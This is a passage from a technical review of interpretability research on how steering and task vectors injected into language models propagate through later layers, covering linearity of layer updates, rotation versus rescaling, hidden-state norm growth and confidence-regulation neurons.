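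The experiment used far fewer samples than required. The team fit $W$ on the same prompts that trained the SST-2 vectors, and limited that set to the size of the evaluation set, which they capped at 1,000. With one noisy copy per prompt, as the procedure describes, $n$ is at most 1,000, or about 2% of the requirement if $C_0$ is 1. At least 3,096 of the 4,096 dimensions then contain no data. In those dimensions, $W$ depends on its starting values and the optimizer rather than on the language model.

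More data would help, but meeting the stated condition wouldn't make the bound useful. The denominator of the error bound contains the factor

$$\frac{1}{4d} - C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2d/\delta)}{n}},$$

and the proof needs $C_2$ to be at least 1. At 49,000 copies the left term is 0.00006 and the right one at least 0.016, so the factor is negative. The formula then gives either a negative bound, which is meaningless, or a permitted error larger than the true matrix itself. Making the factor positive would take more than 3 billion copies. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for this experiment or for any experiment of a realistic size.

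The 1,000 copies still give a good estimate of the average output $W\theta$, because they all contain $\theta$. Estimates that depend on the rest of $W$ are doubtful. These include the proxy, though its accuracy test supports it independently, and the rotation that Yang and colleagues later extract from $W$, which has less support.

### How linear are the layers?

Attention, MLPs and normalization are all nonlinear, but a layer responds approximately linearly to small changes in its hidden state, as any smooth function does to small changes in its input. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this linear approximation for the effect of steering on the logits and notes that the full map includes several nonlinear parts. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) gives similar formulas for a single MLP. Their error grows with the square of the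 shift, so halving the shift cuts the error to about a quarter.

A task vector isn't small in this sense, because it has to change the model's answer on most prompts. The theorem assumes that the linear model's errors are random and average to zero, but errors caused by curvature may not. A normalization step, for example, shrinks the effect of any large vector on every prompt.

In the steering experiments described earlier, log-odds changed almost linearly with steering strength over a moderate range. This supports linearity when a vector gets longer along one direction. Using a single matrix $W$ requires a stronger assumption, that the same linear map holds for all directions and all queries.

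Yang and colleagues tested the stronger claim with a second matrix, which maps the whole hidden state after the injection to the final hidden state. They fitted it on one set of reviews, applied it to the states for another set and decoded the results with the unembedding. This was much more accurate than decoding the intermediate states directly, and they take this as a sign that the updates are strongly linear. The evidence for linearity is weaker than they suggest, because a fitted linear readout can also find an answer that the model later extracts nonlinearly. The tuned lens works in much the same way, and its success doesn't show that the layers it skips are linear.

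Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, measured the linearity of single layers more directly. The study covers DistilGPT2, four Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and two Mamba models, which have no attention. For a given hidden state, Yoo took the 64 most similar states at that layer and fitted a linear map from them to the corresponding states one layer later. Each map can't use information from other tokens. The approximation as a whole isn't linear, because each neighbourhood has its own map.

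Yoo measured the fit by the length of the error relative to the length of the true state. Yoo then replaced the true state with the predicted one, ran the remaining layers and measured the KL divergence between the original and new output distributions. For comparison, Yoo also fitted small neural networks in place of the linear maps.

| Error group | Error, linear maps | Error, small networks | KL, linear maps | KL, small networks |
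|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| Middle | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.0027 | 0.0019 |
| High | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |

In the high-error group, the small networks come only slightly closer to the true state than the linear maps do, but they disturb the output a third as much. The linear maps must be missing something in this group that matters to the prediction. In the low-error group, the linear maps do better than the networks. So only some updates are close to linear, and the larger errors are often in the intermediate layers, where researchers usually inject task vectors.

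Across the seven models, the average rank correlation between the error and the change in the output ranged from 0.32 in DistilGPT2 to 0.91 in Pythia-70M. Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in what the local maps miss. Much of the correlation has a simpler explanation, since replacing a state with a worse copy normally disturbs the output more, whatever the error consists of. Adding random errors of the same length would show whether the part the maps miss has a larger effect.

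The figures may also overstate the nonlinearity. These models have between 512 and 2,048 dimensions, so 64 neighbours can't determine a full linear map, and some of the error comes from a lack of data. The KL divergences are small even in the worst group. For a single layer of a small model, a local linear map is often good enough to preserve the prediction. Yang and colleagues need more than this, because their single matrix must work for all reviews and cover as many as 32 layers.

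Such a matrix is also most likely to work on tasks like SST-2. It predicts the same change $W\theta$ for every query, so it can't favor Paris for one query and Cairo for another, but on SST-2 the zero-shot state may already lean toward the right label. In ordinary prompts with examples, Yang, Cho and Inoue found that task-learning heads turn the hidden state toward the correct label's row and away from the others, while task-recognition heads keep it close to the space spanned by all the labels. $W\theta$ cannot represent the turn toward the correct label, because that turn depends on the query.

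### Splitting the matrix into a rotation and a stretch

To explain why early and late vectors behave differently, Yang and colleagues split each fitted matrix using the polar decomposition,

$$W = QS.$$

Here $S$ stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes, by a factor of zero or more on each axis. $Q$ then rotates the result, possibly with a reflection, without changing any lengths. Every square matrix has such a decomposition.

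They applied $Q$ by itself to the task vectors and found three things:

- Task alignment rose substantially, most of all for vectors from early layers.
- Early vectors now decoded to words related to the task.
- The cosine similarity between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ rose with depth, so $Q$ turned late vectors less than early ones.

From this they infer that all task vectors work in the same way, by moving the hidden state toward the labels. Later layers must first rotate an early vector, and their attention heads do most of the rotation. A late vector already points in the right direction, so the remaining layers mainly lengthen it.

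The decoded words are not fully independent of the fit. Since the early vector makes the model answer "positive" or "negative", the change it causes in the final state must favour those tokens. $W$ was fitted to reproduce that change, so $W\theta$ should be expected to decode to them. The test's new finding is that $Q$ gives readable words even without $S$.

Results were mostly similar in the other seven models. The proxy vectors nearly matched the originals except at a few layers. Applying $Q$ increased task alignment, and the cosine between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ rose steadily with depth in every model. Late injection again changed the three measures immediately, while early injection changed them only after a few layers. But the team searched for the exact switching depth in only one model.

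The decoded words varied more. In Llama-3-8B, the layer 8 vector decodes to fragments such as "tring" and "erk", and the layer 24 vector decodes to variants of "positive" and "negative". In Llama-2-13B, the early vector already has "negative" as its top token and "positive" in tenth place. In Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, even the late vectors decode to unrelated tokens, including many Chinese words. Those vectors may still slightly favour the labels, since a list of ten tokens would miss a small preference, but the lists don't support the idea that late vectors plainly point at the labels.

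### Are late vectors mainly stretched?

The abstract by Yang and colleagues states that later task vectors are "predominantly scaled in magnitude". The decomposition doesn't establish this, because $S$ can turn a vector as well as lengthen it. Suppose $S$ multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad S\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

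The vector lengthens and turns by 31 degrees. This $S$ can turn a vector by up to 37 degrees, and an $S$ that shrinks some axes almost to zero can turn one by nearly 90 degrees. $S$ keeps a vector's direction only if the vector lies along one of the axes or $S$ stretches all axes equally. The later layers can therefore change the vector's direction even when the cosine between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ is near 1.

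The reverse inference fails too. Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix leaves the vector $(1, 0)$ unchanged. In the matrix's polar decomposition, $S$ turns that vector by 45 degrees without lengthening it, and $Q$ turns it back. The cosine between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ is 0.71, even though the full matrix doesn't turn the vector. So a large turn by $Q$ in the early layers doesn't by itself prove that those layers turn the task vector.

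Another problem is that $Q$ is unique only if $W$ has an inverse, and the data leave most dimensions undetermined. Because $Q$ depends on all of $W$, the undetermined part could affect $Q\theta$ even though $W\theta$ is well estimated.

The rise of the cosine with depth has a simple cause that has nothing to do with tasks. The residual stream still carries $\theta$ itself to the final layer. With $I$ for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and $R$ for the linear part of the later layers' response,

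$$W\theta = \theta + R\,\theta, \qquad\text{or}\qquad W = I + R.$$

Fewer responses are added when fewer layers remain. After the last layer, $R$ is zero and $W$, $Q$ and $S$ are all the identity, so the cosine reaches 1 for any vector. Computing the same curve for random vectors would be a useful control. If their cosines rise just as fast, the curve reflects a general property of the residual stream rather than how the model handles tasks.

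Near the end of the network, where $W$ is close to the identity, it barely rotates or stretches the task vector, which passes through nearly unchanged. The claim that stretching takes over is based on the decline in rotation, not on a measured increase in length. A late vector may well get longer, but the cosine between $\theta$ and $Q\theta$ doesn't measure length.

### Evidence from vectors trained for mathematics

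An injected vector can be followed without fitting any matrix. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) did this with steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. They trained each layer's vector separately on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded solutions ending in the correct answer. Unlike the task vectors on SST-2, these vectors act throughout a long solution, and no fixed pair of labels defines success.

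For each injection layer, the team computed the change in the hidden states at every later layer, then used cosine similarity to compare each token's change with the average change. In Qwen, the cosine was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, fell gradually but stayed above 0.3, and rose again toward the end. In Llama, it was lowest in the middle layers.

These numbers show how much a single $W\theta$ can leave out. If a change has a cosine of 0.8 with the average, the average accounts for 64% of its squared length, but at 0.3 it accounts for only 9%. So in the middle of the network, the effect of such a vector depends heavily on the text, while at the final layer the changes become more uniform. A matrix fitted only to the final states could look quite accurate even though the middle layers respond differently to each input.

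The results support rotation for vectors injected early. As the change such a vector causes moves up through the layers, it becomes almost orthogonal to the vectors trained for those layers. By the final layer, however, the average changes caused by all the vectors except the last one have pairwise cosines of at least 0.75, so many different starting directions lead to similar final ones. This is roughly what Yang and colleagues describe for sentiment. These changes form two clusters, one for injections at layers 0–17 and one for layers 18–26.

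The last layer's vector has an effect on the final state that differs from the effects of the others, with a cosine of only about 0.21. If late vectors already pointed where the early ones end up, this cosine should be high. Sinii and colleagues found that the last vector in Qwen mostly promotes the word "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt gave about 75% of that vector's benefit. No layers remain to process the last vector, so it can only favour particular tokens, and training made it favour a useful one.

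The vector for the second-to-last layer passes through just one more layer, so it is the best test of whether late vectors travel mainly along the residual stream. Adding it after that layer instead of before it leaves only the direct path to the unembedding. In Qwen, this lowered accuracy to about the level of the last-layer vector. When the vector skipped only the layer's attention, over half of the benefit of passing through the layer remained, so the MLP contributes much of that benefit. In Llama, skipping attention preserved about 70%. Even a single layer can therefore add something that lengthening the vector wouldn't.

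It is unclear how far this carries over to sentiment. Promoting "positive" and "negative" is nearly the whole task on SST-2, whereas promoting "To" is only a small part of solving a math problem. Late task vectors may need no further processing when a task has a few fixed labels. For other tasks, how the last few layers respond to the vector could matter more than its length.

### What would settle the question

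The direct measurement is the angle between the injected vector and the change it causes in the final state. This needs no matrix, since the average change $\bar\Delta$ comes straight from runs with and without the vector. It can be split into a part along $\theta$ and a part $r$ at right angles to it:

$$\bar\Delta = \alpha\,\theta + r, \qquad r\cdot\theta = 0.$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the tangent of the angle is $\|r\|/(\alpha\|\theta\|)$. Here $\alpha$ measures how much the original vector has grown, and $r$ is everything the later layers have added in new directions. If the layers only lengthen the vector, $r$ is zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

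A small angle isn't enough to show that lengthening matters more than rotation, because the part along $\theta$ may contribute little to the logits. Suppose $\theta$ has length 1, $\alpha$ is 2 and $r$ has length 0.5, so the angle is only 14 degrees. Suppose also that a label's unembedding row has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with $\theta$ and 0.8 with $r$. Before the final normalization, the part along $\theta$ raises the label's logit by $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$ and $r$ raises it by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so two-thirds of the effect comes from the small turn. Reporting the two products separately for each layer, on several tasks, would show which part contributes more.

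The growth of the vector also needs something to compare it with. A vector that gets longer turns the whole state further only if it outgrows the rest of that state, so the relevant ratio is

$$\frac{\|\bar\Delta\|\,/\,\|\theta\|}{\|h^L\|\,/\,\|h^l\|},$$

where $h^l$ and $h^L$ are the zero-shot states at the injection layer and the last layer. Suppose the vector becomes three times as long on its way to the last layer while the rest of the state becomes six times as long. If the vector started at half the length of the state and stays at right angles to it, it turns the state by 27 degrees at the injection layer but only by 14 degrees at the end. Measured by itself, this vector has been stretched threefold, but its influence on the direction of the final state has fallen by about half.

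## Does the norm of the hidden state matter to the output?

How much a task vector changes a hidden state's direction depends on the state's norm, which varies widely from the first layer to the last. Doubling the final hidden state does not change the output, but doubling the state at an earlier layer can, because the later layers then add their updates to a longer vector.

### Why norms grow with depth

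When a layer adds an update $\Delta$ to a state $h$, the new squared norm is

$$\|h+\Delta\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + 2\,h\cdot\Delta + \|\Delta\|^2.$$

Adding an update u to a state h gives a state with squared length |h|² + 2h·u + |u|². An update at right angles to the state always lengthens it, because the middle term is zero. An update shortens the state only when it points against it strongly enough to make the middle term negative and larger in size than |u|². Suppose a state starts with length 1 and every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. After 3 layers the state has length 2, and the next update turns it by 27 degrees. After 63 layers it has length 8, and the next update turns it by 7 degrees.

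*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) measured the norm of the hidden state across the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten school-level maths questions from GSM8K. The norm rose quickly with depth, while the layers' outputs grew more slowly. Each layer's contribution relative to the hidden state was fairly steady in the first half of the network, then dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again in the last few layers.

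A layer could in principle keep up with a growing hidden state by writing longer updates. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, give two reasons why this is difficult. Longer updates need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes during training. And in most current models, attention and the MLP read a normalized copy of the hidden state, so a layer has no information about the state's length for a particular token. It can match its updates to the typical length, but they will be too long for some tokens and too short for others. In their experiments, the norms in standard models were up to 120 times as large as those in a redesigned model that keeps length and direction separate.

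Late layers can affect the output even when their relative updates are small. When Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in the second half of a model, the layers that followed behaved much as before, but the output suffered about as much as when they skipped earlier layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) uses the similarity between layers to estimate how many effectively different states a model goes through. It finds between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. Even a model whose layers all made unrelated updates would score just under 2, because each state contains all the earlier updates. Most models score somewhat below that, largely because their updates are correlated.

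### What a longer state changes

The effect of the norm at an intermediate layer has an exact description. Suppose we multiply a state $h$ by $c$. The next attention block or MLP reads the normalized state, which is the same as before, so it writes the same update $f(h)$. The new state is

$$c\,h + f(h) = c\left(h + \frac{f(h)}{c}\right).$$

The block after that ignores the factor in front of the brackets, and so do all the others up to the final normalization. Multiplying a hidden state by $c$ therefore has the same effect on the output as dividing everything the later layers write at that position by $c$. (This ignores a tiny constant that models add when normalizing, to avoid dividing by zero.)

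For example, a later update of $(0, 3)$ turns the state $(4, 0)$ by 37 degrees. If we double the state first, the same update gives $(8, 3)$, a turn of 21 degrees. Halving the update instead gives $(4, 1.5)$, which points in the same direction as $(8, 3)$.

The norm of the hidden state determines how much its existing content counts relative to what later layers add. Those layers don't receive the norm as a separate signal. Knowing this makes experiments that change the norm easier to interpret, because each one also weakens or strengthens all later updates relative to the existing state.

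### Parallel and perpendicular updates

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, split each update into a part along the incoming state $z$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$\Delta = \alpha z + \Delta_\perp, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\Delta\cdot z}{\|z\|^2}, \qquad \Delta_\perp\cdot z = 0.$$

The new state is then

$$z + \Delta = (1+\alpha)\,z + \Delta_\perp.$$

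The parallel part rescales the old content, and the perpendicular part adds something in a new direction. But the two don't act independently. As long as $1+\alpha$ is positive, the state turns by an angle $\varphi$ with

$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\|\Delta_\perp\|}{(1+\alpha)\,\|z\|}.$$

If $z$ has length 4 and $\Delta_\perp$ has length 3, the state turns by 27 degrees when $\alpha = 0.5$, by 37 degrees when $\alpha = 0$ and by 56 degrees when $\alpha = -0.5$. Removing the parallel part of an update therefore changes the direction of the result as well as its length.

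He and colleagues scaled one part by a chosen factor in every layer of Qwen3-1.7B and left the other unchanged. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), where lower is better. Removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity by tens of thousands of points when they edited attention and by millions when they edited the MLPs. Even small changes to the perpendicular part raised perplexity substantially.

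The collapse after completely removing the perpendicular part isn't surprising, because that part has every dimension except one. An attention block limited to the parallel part can only lengthen or shorten a token's own state, so it can pass on almost nothing from the rest of the prompt. The damage from small changes is better evidence that models depend on the exact size of these updates.

Edits inside the attention heads had the smallest effect. Here, "parallel" means parallel to the token's own value vector, which is what a head passes on when a token attends to itself. In these experiments, He and colleagues left the token's own contribution unchanged and edited only what came from other tokens. Multiplying the parallel part by any factor between 0 and 1 changed perplexity by less than one point, and factors up to 3 changed it by at most 1.3.

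This result is weak evidence about the norm of the hidden state, because the head's output matrix converts the edited vector into an update, and a change along the value vector generally doesn't become a change along the hidden state. The edits to the complete output of attention or an MLP are more relevant. The table gives average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks after removing the parallel part of attention in each of these ways.

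| Parallel part removed | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 73.4% |
| Along the value vector, other tokens' messages only | 60.1% | 73.3% |
| Along the value vector, including the token's own message | 53.4% | 63.4% |
| Along the hidden state | 59.2% | 70.7% |

(He and colleagues measured the last row's drop against a separate baseline, so its comparison with the first row is approximate.)

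Removing the parallel messages from other tokens, while keeping the token's own message, does harm when a model must find and use information far back in its prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, this mild edit reduced average accuracy on 13 tasks from 86.9% to 75.6% with prompts of 4,000 tokens, and from 79.3% to 62.0% with 12,000 tokens. They describe the removed messages as redundant provided that the token's own message stays, but their tests with long prompts don't quite support this.

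The MLPs were the most sensitive to edits parallel to the hidden state, and perplexity rose quickly once the parallel part was scaled by a factor outside the range from 0 to 1. Compounding across layers may explain the sensitivity. Suppose the parallel part of the update is $\alpha = 0.1$ times the hidden state in each of 28 layers. The old content then grows $1.1^{28} \approx 14$ times. Tripling the parallel part raises this to $1.3^{28} \approx 1{,}550$ times, so the last layers' updates have only about a hundredth of their usual weight. Real values of $\alpha$ vary between layers and can be negative, but the example shows how an edit that adds no new direction can still ruin the output.

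A model can learn to do without some of these parallel updates. He and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the parallel part of attention removed throughout. At 2.7 billion parameters, removing the part parallel to the hidden state raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 60.2% to 60.9%, and removing the part parallel to the value vector raised it to 61.7%. The damage that removal causes in existing models therefore partly reflects the balance between old and new content that they happened to learn.

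### Rotating a state or rescaling it

A fair comparison of direction and norm should move the state equally far in both cases. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, did this for a chosen distance $\delta$. To change the norm of a state of length $r$, they multiplied it by $1 \pm \delta/r$. To change its direction, they turned it toward a random perpendicular direction by an angle $\theta$ with

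$$\cos\theta = 1 - \frac{\delta^2}{2r^2}.$$

With $r = 20$ and $\delta = 5$, the state either becomes 25% longer or shorter, or turns by 14 degrees.

One experiment changed every token's hidden state at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. It measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which was 4.107 without any change. It also measured accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The model did so for 89.5% of the pairs without any change.

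| $\delta$ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Accuracy, rescaling | Accuracy, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not given | not given |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0% | 77.1% |

At the smallest distance, rotation added about 40 times as much loss as rescaling, which is roughly what we would expect from the exact description above. Lengthening a state from 20 to 21 weakens later updates by about 5%, while rotating it adds content that every later layer takes as input.

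The results at large distances are harder to interpret because the changes repeat over eight layers. If the sign is redrawn at each layer, four reductions in a row with $\delta = 5$ could shrink a state of length 20 to zero, ignoring what the layers add in between, and a fifth would reverse its direction. The original norms were between about 15 and 25, so a single reduction with $\delta = 20$ could also reverse a short state. Some of the damage from "rescaling" at large distances may therefore come from reversing the state's direction.

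The grammar test gave the opposite ranking, with rescaling doing more harm than rotation. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm represents how deep a word is in the sentence's grammatical structure, but the correlation between norm and depth was only 0.14, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Loss depends on the probability of the correct word among all words, while the grammar test compares two nearly identical sentences, so damage that affects both sentences equally cancels out. That could explain why accuracy remained at 87.9% after a rotation that nearly doubled the loss, but not why rescaling did more harm.

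Rotation also caused the larger loss in Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B. In TinyLlama-1.1B, however, small changes in norm did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization explains the difference, because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and the other models use LayerNorm. But both types remove the scale of the state, so this explanation is incomplete. Another possibility is that TinyLlama's hidden states have smaller norms, in which case the same $\delta$ would be a much larger relative change and could even reverse the states' direction.

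*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) cites this work and reports a related test on ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. These include Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, which all use RMSNorm, so the results are also relevant to the TinyLlama question.

Guda first set aside the direction of the predicted token's unembedding row and up to 28 directions in which the prompts differed most from one another. The remainder of the state covers thousands of dimensions that are mostly only weakly connected to the next token's logit. About an eighth of the way through the network, Guda either scrambled the direction of this remainder while roughly preserving its length, or halved its length while preserving its direction. On 224 prompts with short answers, the average KL divergence from the original output was 2.8 nats after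 scrambling and 0.047 after halving, a ratio of about 60. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is the natural one.)

Halving a vector moves it by half its length, whereas replacing it with a perpendicular vector of equal length moves it by 1.41 times its length, nearly three times as far. This difference probably explains only a small part of the 60-fold gap. In Pythia-410M, rotating the state 2.5 times as far, from $\delta = 2$ to $\delta = 5$, increased the added loss only about fourfold.

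Halving the norm of a hidden state at an early layer probably has little direct effect on the output. Hidden states are still short there, and later layers add much longer updates, so the early state contributes only a small share of the final state even before it is halved. Scrambling the early state also affects those long updates, because it changes the input to every later layer. Halving might have a larger effect near the end of the network, where the current state makes up most of the final one.

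The same growth could also explain a result that Guda attributes to repair by later layers. Guda rotated the part of the state in which prompts differ most by about 100 degrees at the early layer. By the second-to-last layer, that part was within 2 degrees of its original direction in all seven dense models (models that use all their weights for every token). Some of this may be active repair, but dilution would have the same effect. Rotating a vector of length 1 by 100 degrees moves its tip by 1.53. If later layers add their usual content in the same directions and the total reaches a length of 50, the remaining angle is under 2 degrees, even though the original disturbance is still present.

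### Changing the norm under strong steering

Random rotations show that models are sensitive to direction, but an injected vector has a chosen direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) varied angle and norm separately for steering vectors that represent truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They used four datasets (two for sentiment) and seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and intervened three-quarters of the way through each network.

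They first trained linear probes to recognize the concepts from the raw hidden state, the state divided by its norm, or the norm alone. Probes on the raw and normalized states were almost equally accurate at every layer, while probes on the norm alone performed near chance, so the norm by itself contains almost no information about these concepts. The similar accuracy is less informative for the Llama and Qwen models because their norms vary little between prompts at middle and late layers, so dividing by the norm hardly changes the data. Gemma is a stronger test because its norms vary much more.

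To steer, they set the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the concept direction to a target $\gamma$, and multiplied the original norm by a factor $\beta$. With $r$ for the original norm, $s$ for the concept direction and $v$ for the direction of the rest of the state, both of length 1, the new state is

$$y = \beta\,r\left(\gamma\,s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;v\right).$$

At $\gamma = 0.7$, the strongest setting, raising $\beta$ from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. The effect on the concept, such as how often the model wrote positive text, stayed within about 2.5 percentage points for $\beta$ from 0.9 to 1.2.

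Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm limits how much information a state can represent, so a longer state can represent the concept along with everything else. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the architecture, because every later block receives a normalized state and so gets the same input whatever $\beta$ is. Setting $\beta = 1.2$ instead reduces the weight of all later updates by a sixth. The improvement in fluency then suggests that part of the damage from strong steering comes from the later layers' response to an unusual state, which this reduction weakens.

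Ordinary addition also lengthens the state. If $x$ starts at right angles to $s$, adding enough of $s$ to reach a cosine of $\gamma$ gives a norm of

$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}},$$

which is 1.4 times the original at $\gamma = 0.7$. Aparin and Gaintseva compared this form of addition with a rotation that reaches the same cosine but keeps the original norm. At high strength, the added vectors did much less damage to perplexity and to accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

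In another comparison from the same paper, by contrast, restoring the original norm after adding one fixed vector at every token made little difference at any strength. Both comparisons changed only the norm, and the average cosine reached the same targets in both, so a simple rule that longer states are more stable can't explain both results.

The difference may come from how the methods treat individual tokens. Adding a fixed vector rotates hidden states with large norms only slightly, while the methods that set a separate target for each token rotate every state to the same cosine similarity with the concept direction. The first token of a prompt often has a hidden state with an extremely large norm, and many attention heads rely on it, so forcing that state toward a concept could be unusually damaging. Excluding the first token from the intervention would be a simple test of this explanation.

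### Neurons that change the model's confidence

The norm has its clearest effect on the output at the final normalization. If the part of the final state that the unembedding maps to zero gets longer while the rest stays the same, the model becomes less confident, as in the four-dimensional example. A real unembedding may not map any direction exactly to zero, but Stolfo and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small, whose states have 768 coordinates, it maps about a dozen directions so close to zero that writing along them barely changes any logit directly.

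"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" identifies neurons in the last layer that have large output weights but little direct effect on the differences between logits. Weight decay should shrink weights that serve no purpose, so the large weights suggest that these neurons are useful. In GPT-2 Small, all six selected neurons write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding ignores. In Llama 2 7B, a similar group writes mostly into the 40 directions, out of 4,096, to which the unembedding responds least. Replacing these neurons' activations with their averages noticeably changed how spread out the output probabilities were, but rarely changed the top token. Similar neurons exist in Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

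The model also uses these neurons in ordinary text. When a passage repeats itself, a model can predict with very high confidence that the repetition will continue. The neurons lower this confidence, which reduces the loss when the prediction is wrong. Figliolia and Millidge explicitly build the same function into their redesigned model, where the separately stored norm controls the temperature of the output.

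If these neurons depend on the final normalization, they should stop working without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm. They changed one normalization step at a time to divide by a fixed number instead of each state's own standard deviation, and trained the model a little after each change. On text like that used for the fine-tuning, this raised the loss by between 0.014 and 0.067 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

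Replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages changed the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but not in the version without normalization. This is expected, because in the last layer, a direction that the unembedding maps to zero can affect the logits only through normalization. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons, so removing normalization explains only part of the change from the original model.

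The altered model was also more confident. The entropy of its output, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first gap as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think losing three neurons is probably not enough to explain so large a change, and that other parts of the model may also handle the more variable inputs less well.

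The norm still matters when normalization is removed, even though the loss rises only slightly. Without the final normalization, a state twice as long gives logits about twice as large, so the model has to learn to control the length. An extra term in the training loss encouraged this. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's state had a norm of about 3,600 with normalization and only 300 to 500 without it, much closer to the norms of the other tokens' states. This control sometimes failed. On the Pile, a varied text collection, the largest model without normalization had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original's 1.01, but its average loss was 130 because it was extremely confident in wrong predictions on a few sequences. Normalization prevents such extreme losses by limiting the size of the logits.

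The altered models also show how much error a frozen normalization scale can introduce into direct logit attribution. In the original GPT-2 Small, the contributions of attention heads calculated with a frozen scale differed from the real effect of removing the heads by 49% of that effect's average size. In the models without normalization, this error is zero. Freezing the scale made hardly any difference for the randomly chosen neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested, probably because a single neuron adds so little to the hidden state. An injected task vector can be as long as the output of many heads, so the larger error found for attention heads is more relevant to task vectors.

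### Do the last layers sharpen the output?

If late layers strengthened the readable part of the state more than the rest, the leading token would pull further ahead. Csordás and colleagues found signs of such a process in Llama 3.1 70B. The cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the state it is added to was negative for much of the first half of the model, so the layers there were partly erasing the existing state. It turned positive around the middle, and from there the layers mostly strengthened what was already present. At about the same depth, the logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction.

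A positive cosine between an update and the state isn't enough to show sharpening, though. Suppose a state has a readable part of length 3 and an unread part of length 4, written $(3, 4)$. An update of $(3, 4)$ has a cosine of 1 with the state but leaves the logits unchanged after normalization, because it doubles both parts. An update of $(3, 0)$ has a cosine of only 0.6, but it raises the readable share of the total length from 0.60 to 0.83, so all differences between logits grow by 39%.

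In the ten instruction-tuned models, Guda measured the angle between the predicted token's unembedding row and the main directions in which hidden states vary across short-answer prompts. The angle averaged 84 degrees but fell to about 73 degrees at the last layer. The unembedding therefore picks up more of the differences between prompts near the end, though most of the variation still points in other directions.

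The last few layers also make larger relative contributions in Llama 3.1 70B, but these need not all increase confidence. The confidence neurons, which are in the last layer, can reduce it. In GPT-2 Small, as described earlier, the last attention heads and the last MLP also lowered the probability of the correct capital. The last layers can therefore both raise and lower confidence, and the size of their updates doesn't show which effect is stronger.

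### How far this applies to task vectors

None of these experiments injected a task vector, so the results that follow from the architecture, such as norm growth, are more likely to apply to task vectors than the others. The layer sweep by Todd and colleagues used the same vector at every layer, so its intervention was weaker at late layers, where the hidden state's norm is larger. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy there. A fairer sweep would scale the vector's norm to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's norm at each layer.

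The confidence neurons should also influence how task vectors affect the output, because they act on the final state regardless of what produced it. If an injected vector changes their activations, it can raise or lower the logit difference between two answers without changing which has the higher logit. Researchers could test this by holding these few neurons at their zero-shot activations during injection and measuring how much of the change in probability remains.

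The rotation results are weaker evidence because random rotations make a model worse, whereas a task vector improves accuracy by turning the state in a particular direction. The experiments show that models are highly sensitive to direction in general, which makes a directional explanation of task vectors plausible, but they don't measure how much of a task vector's effect depends on direction.

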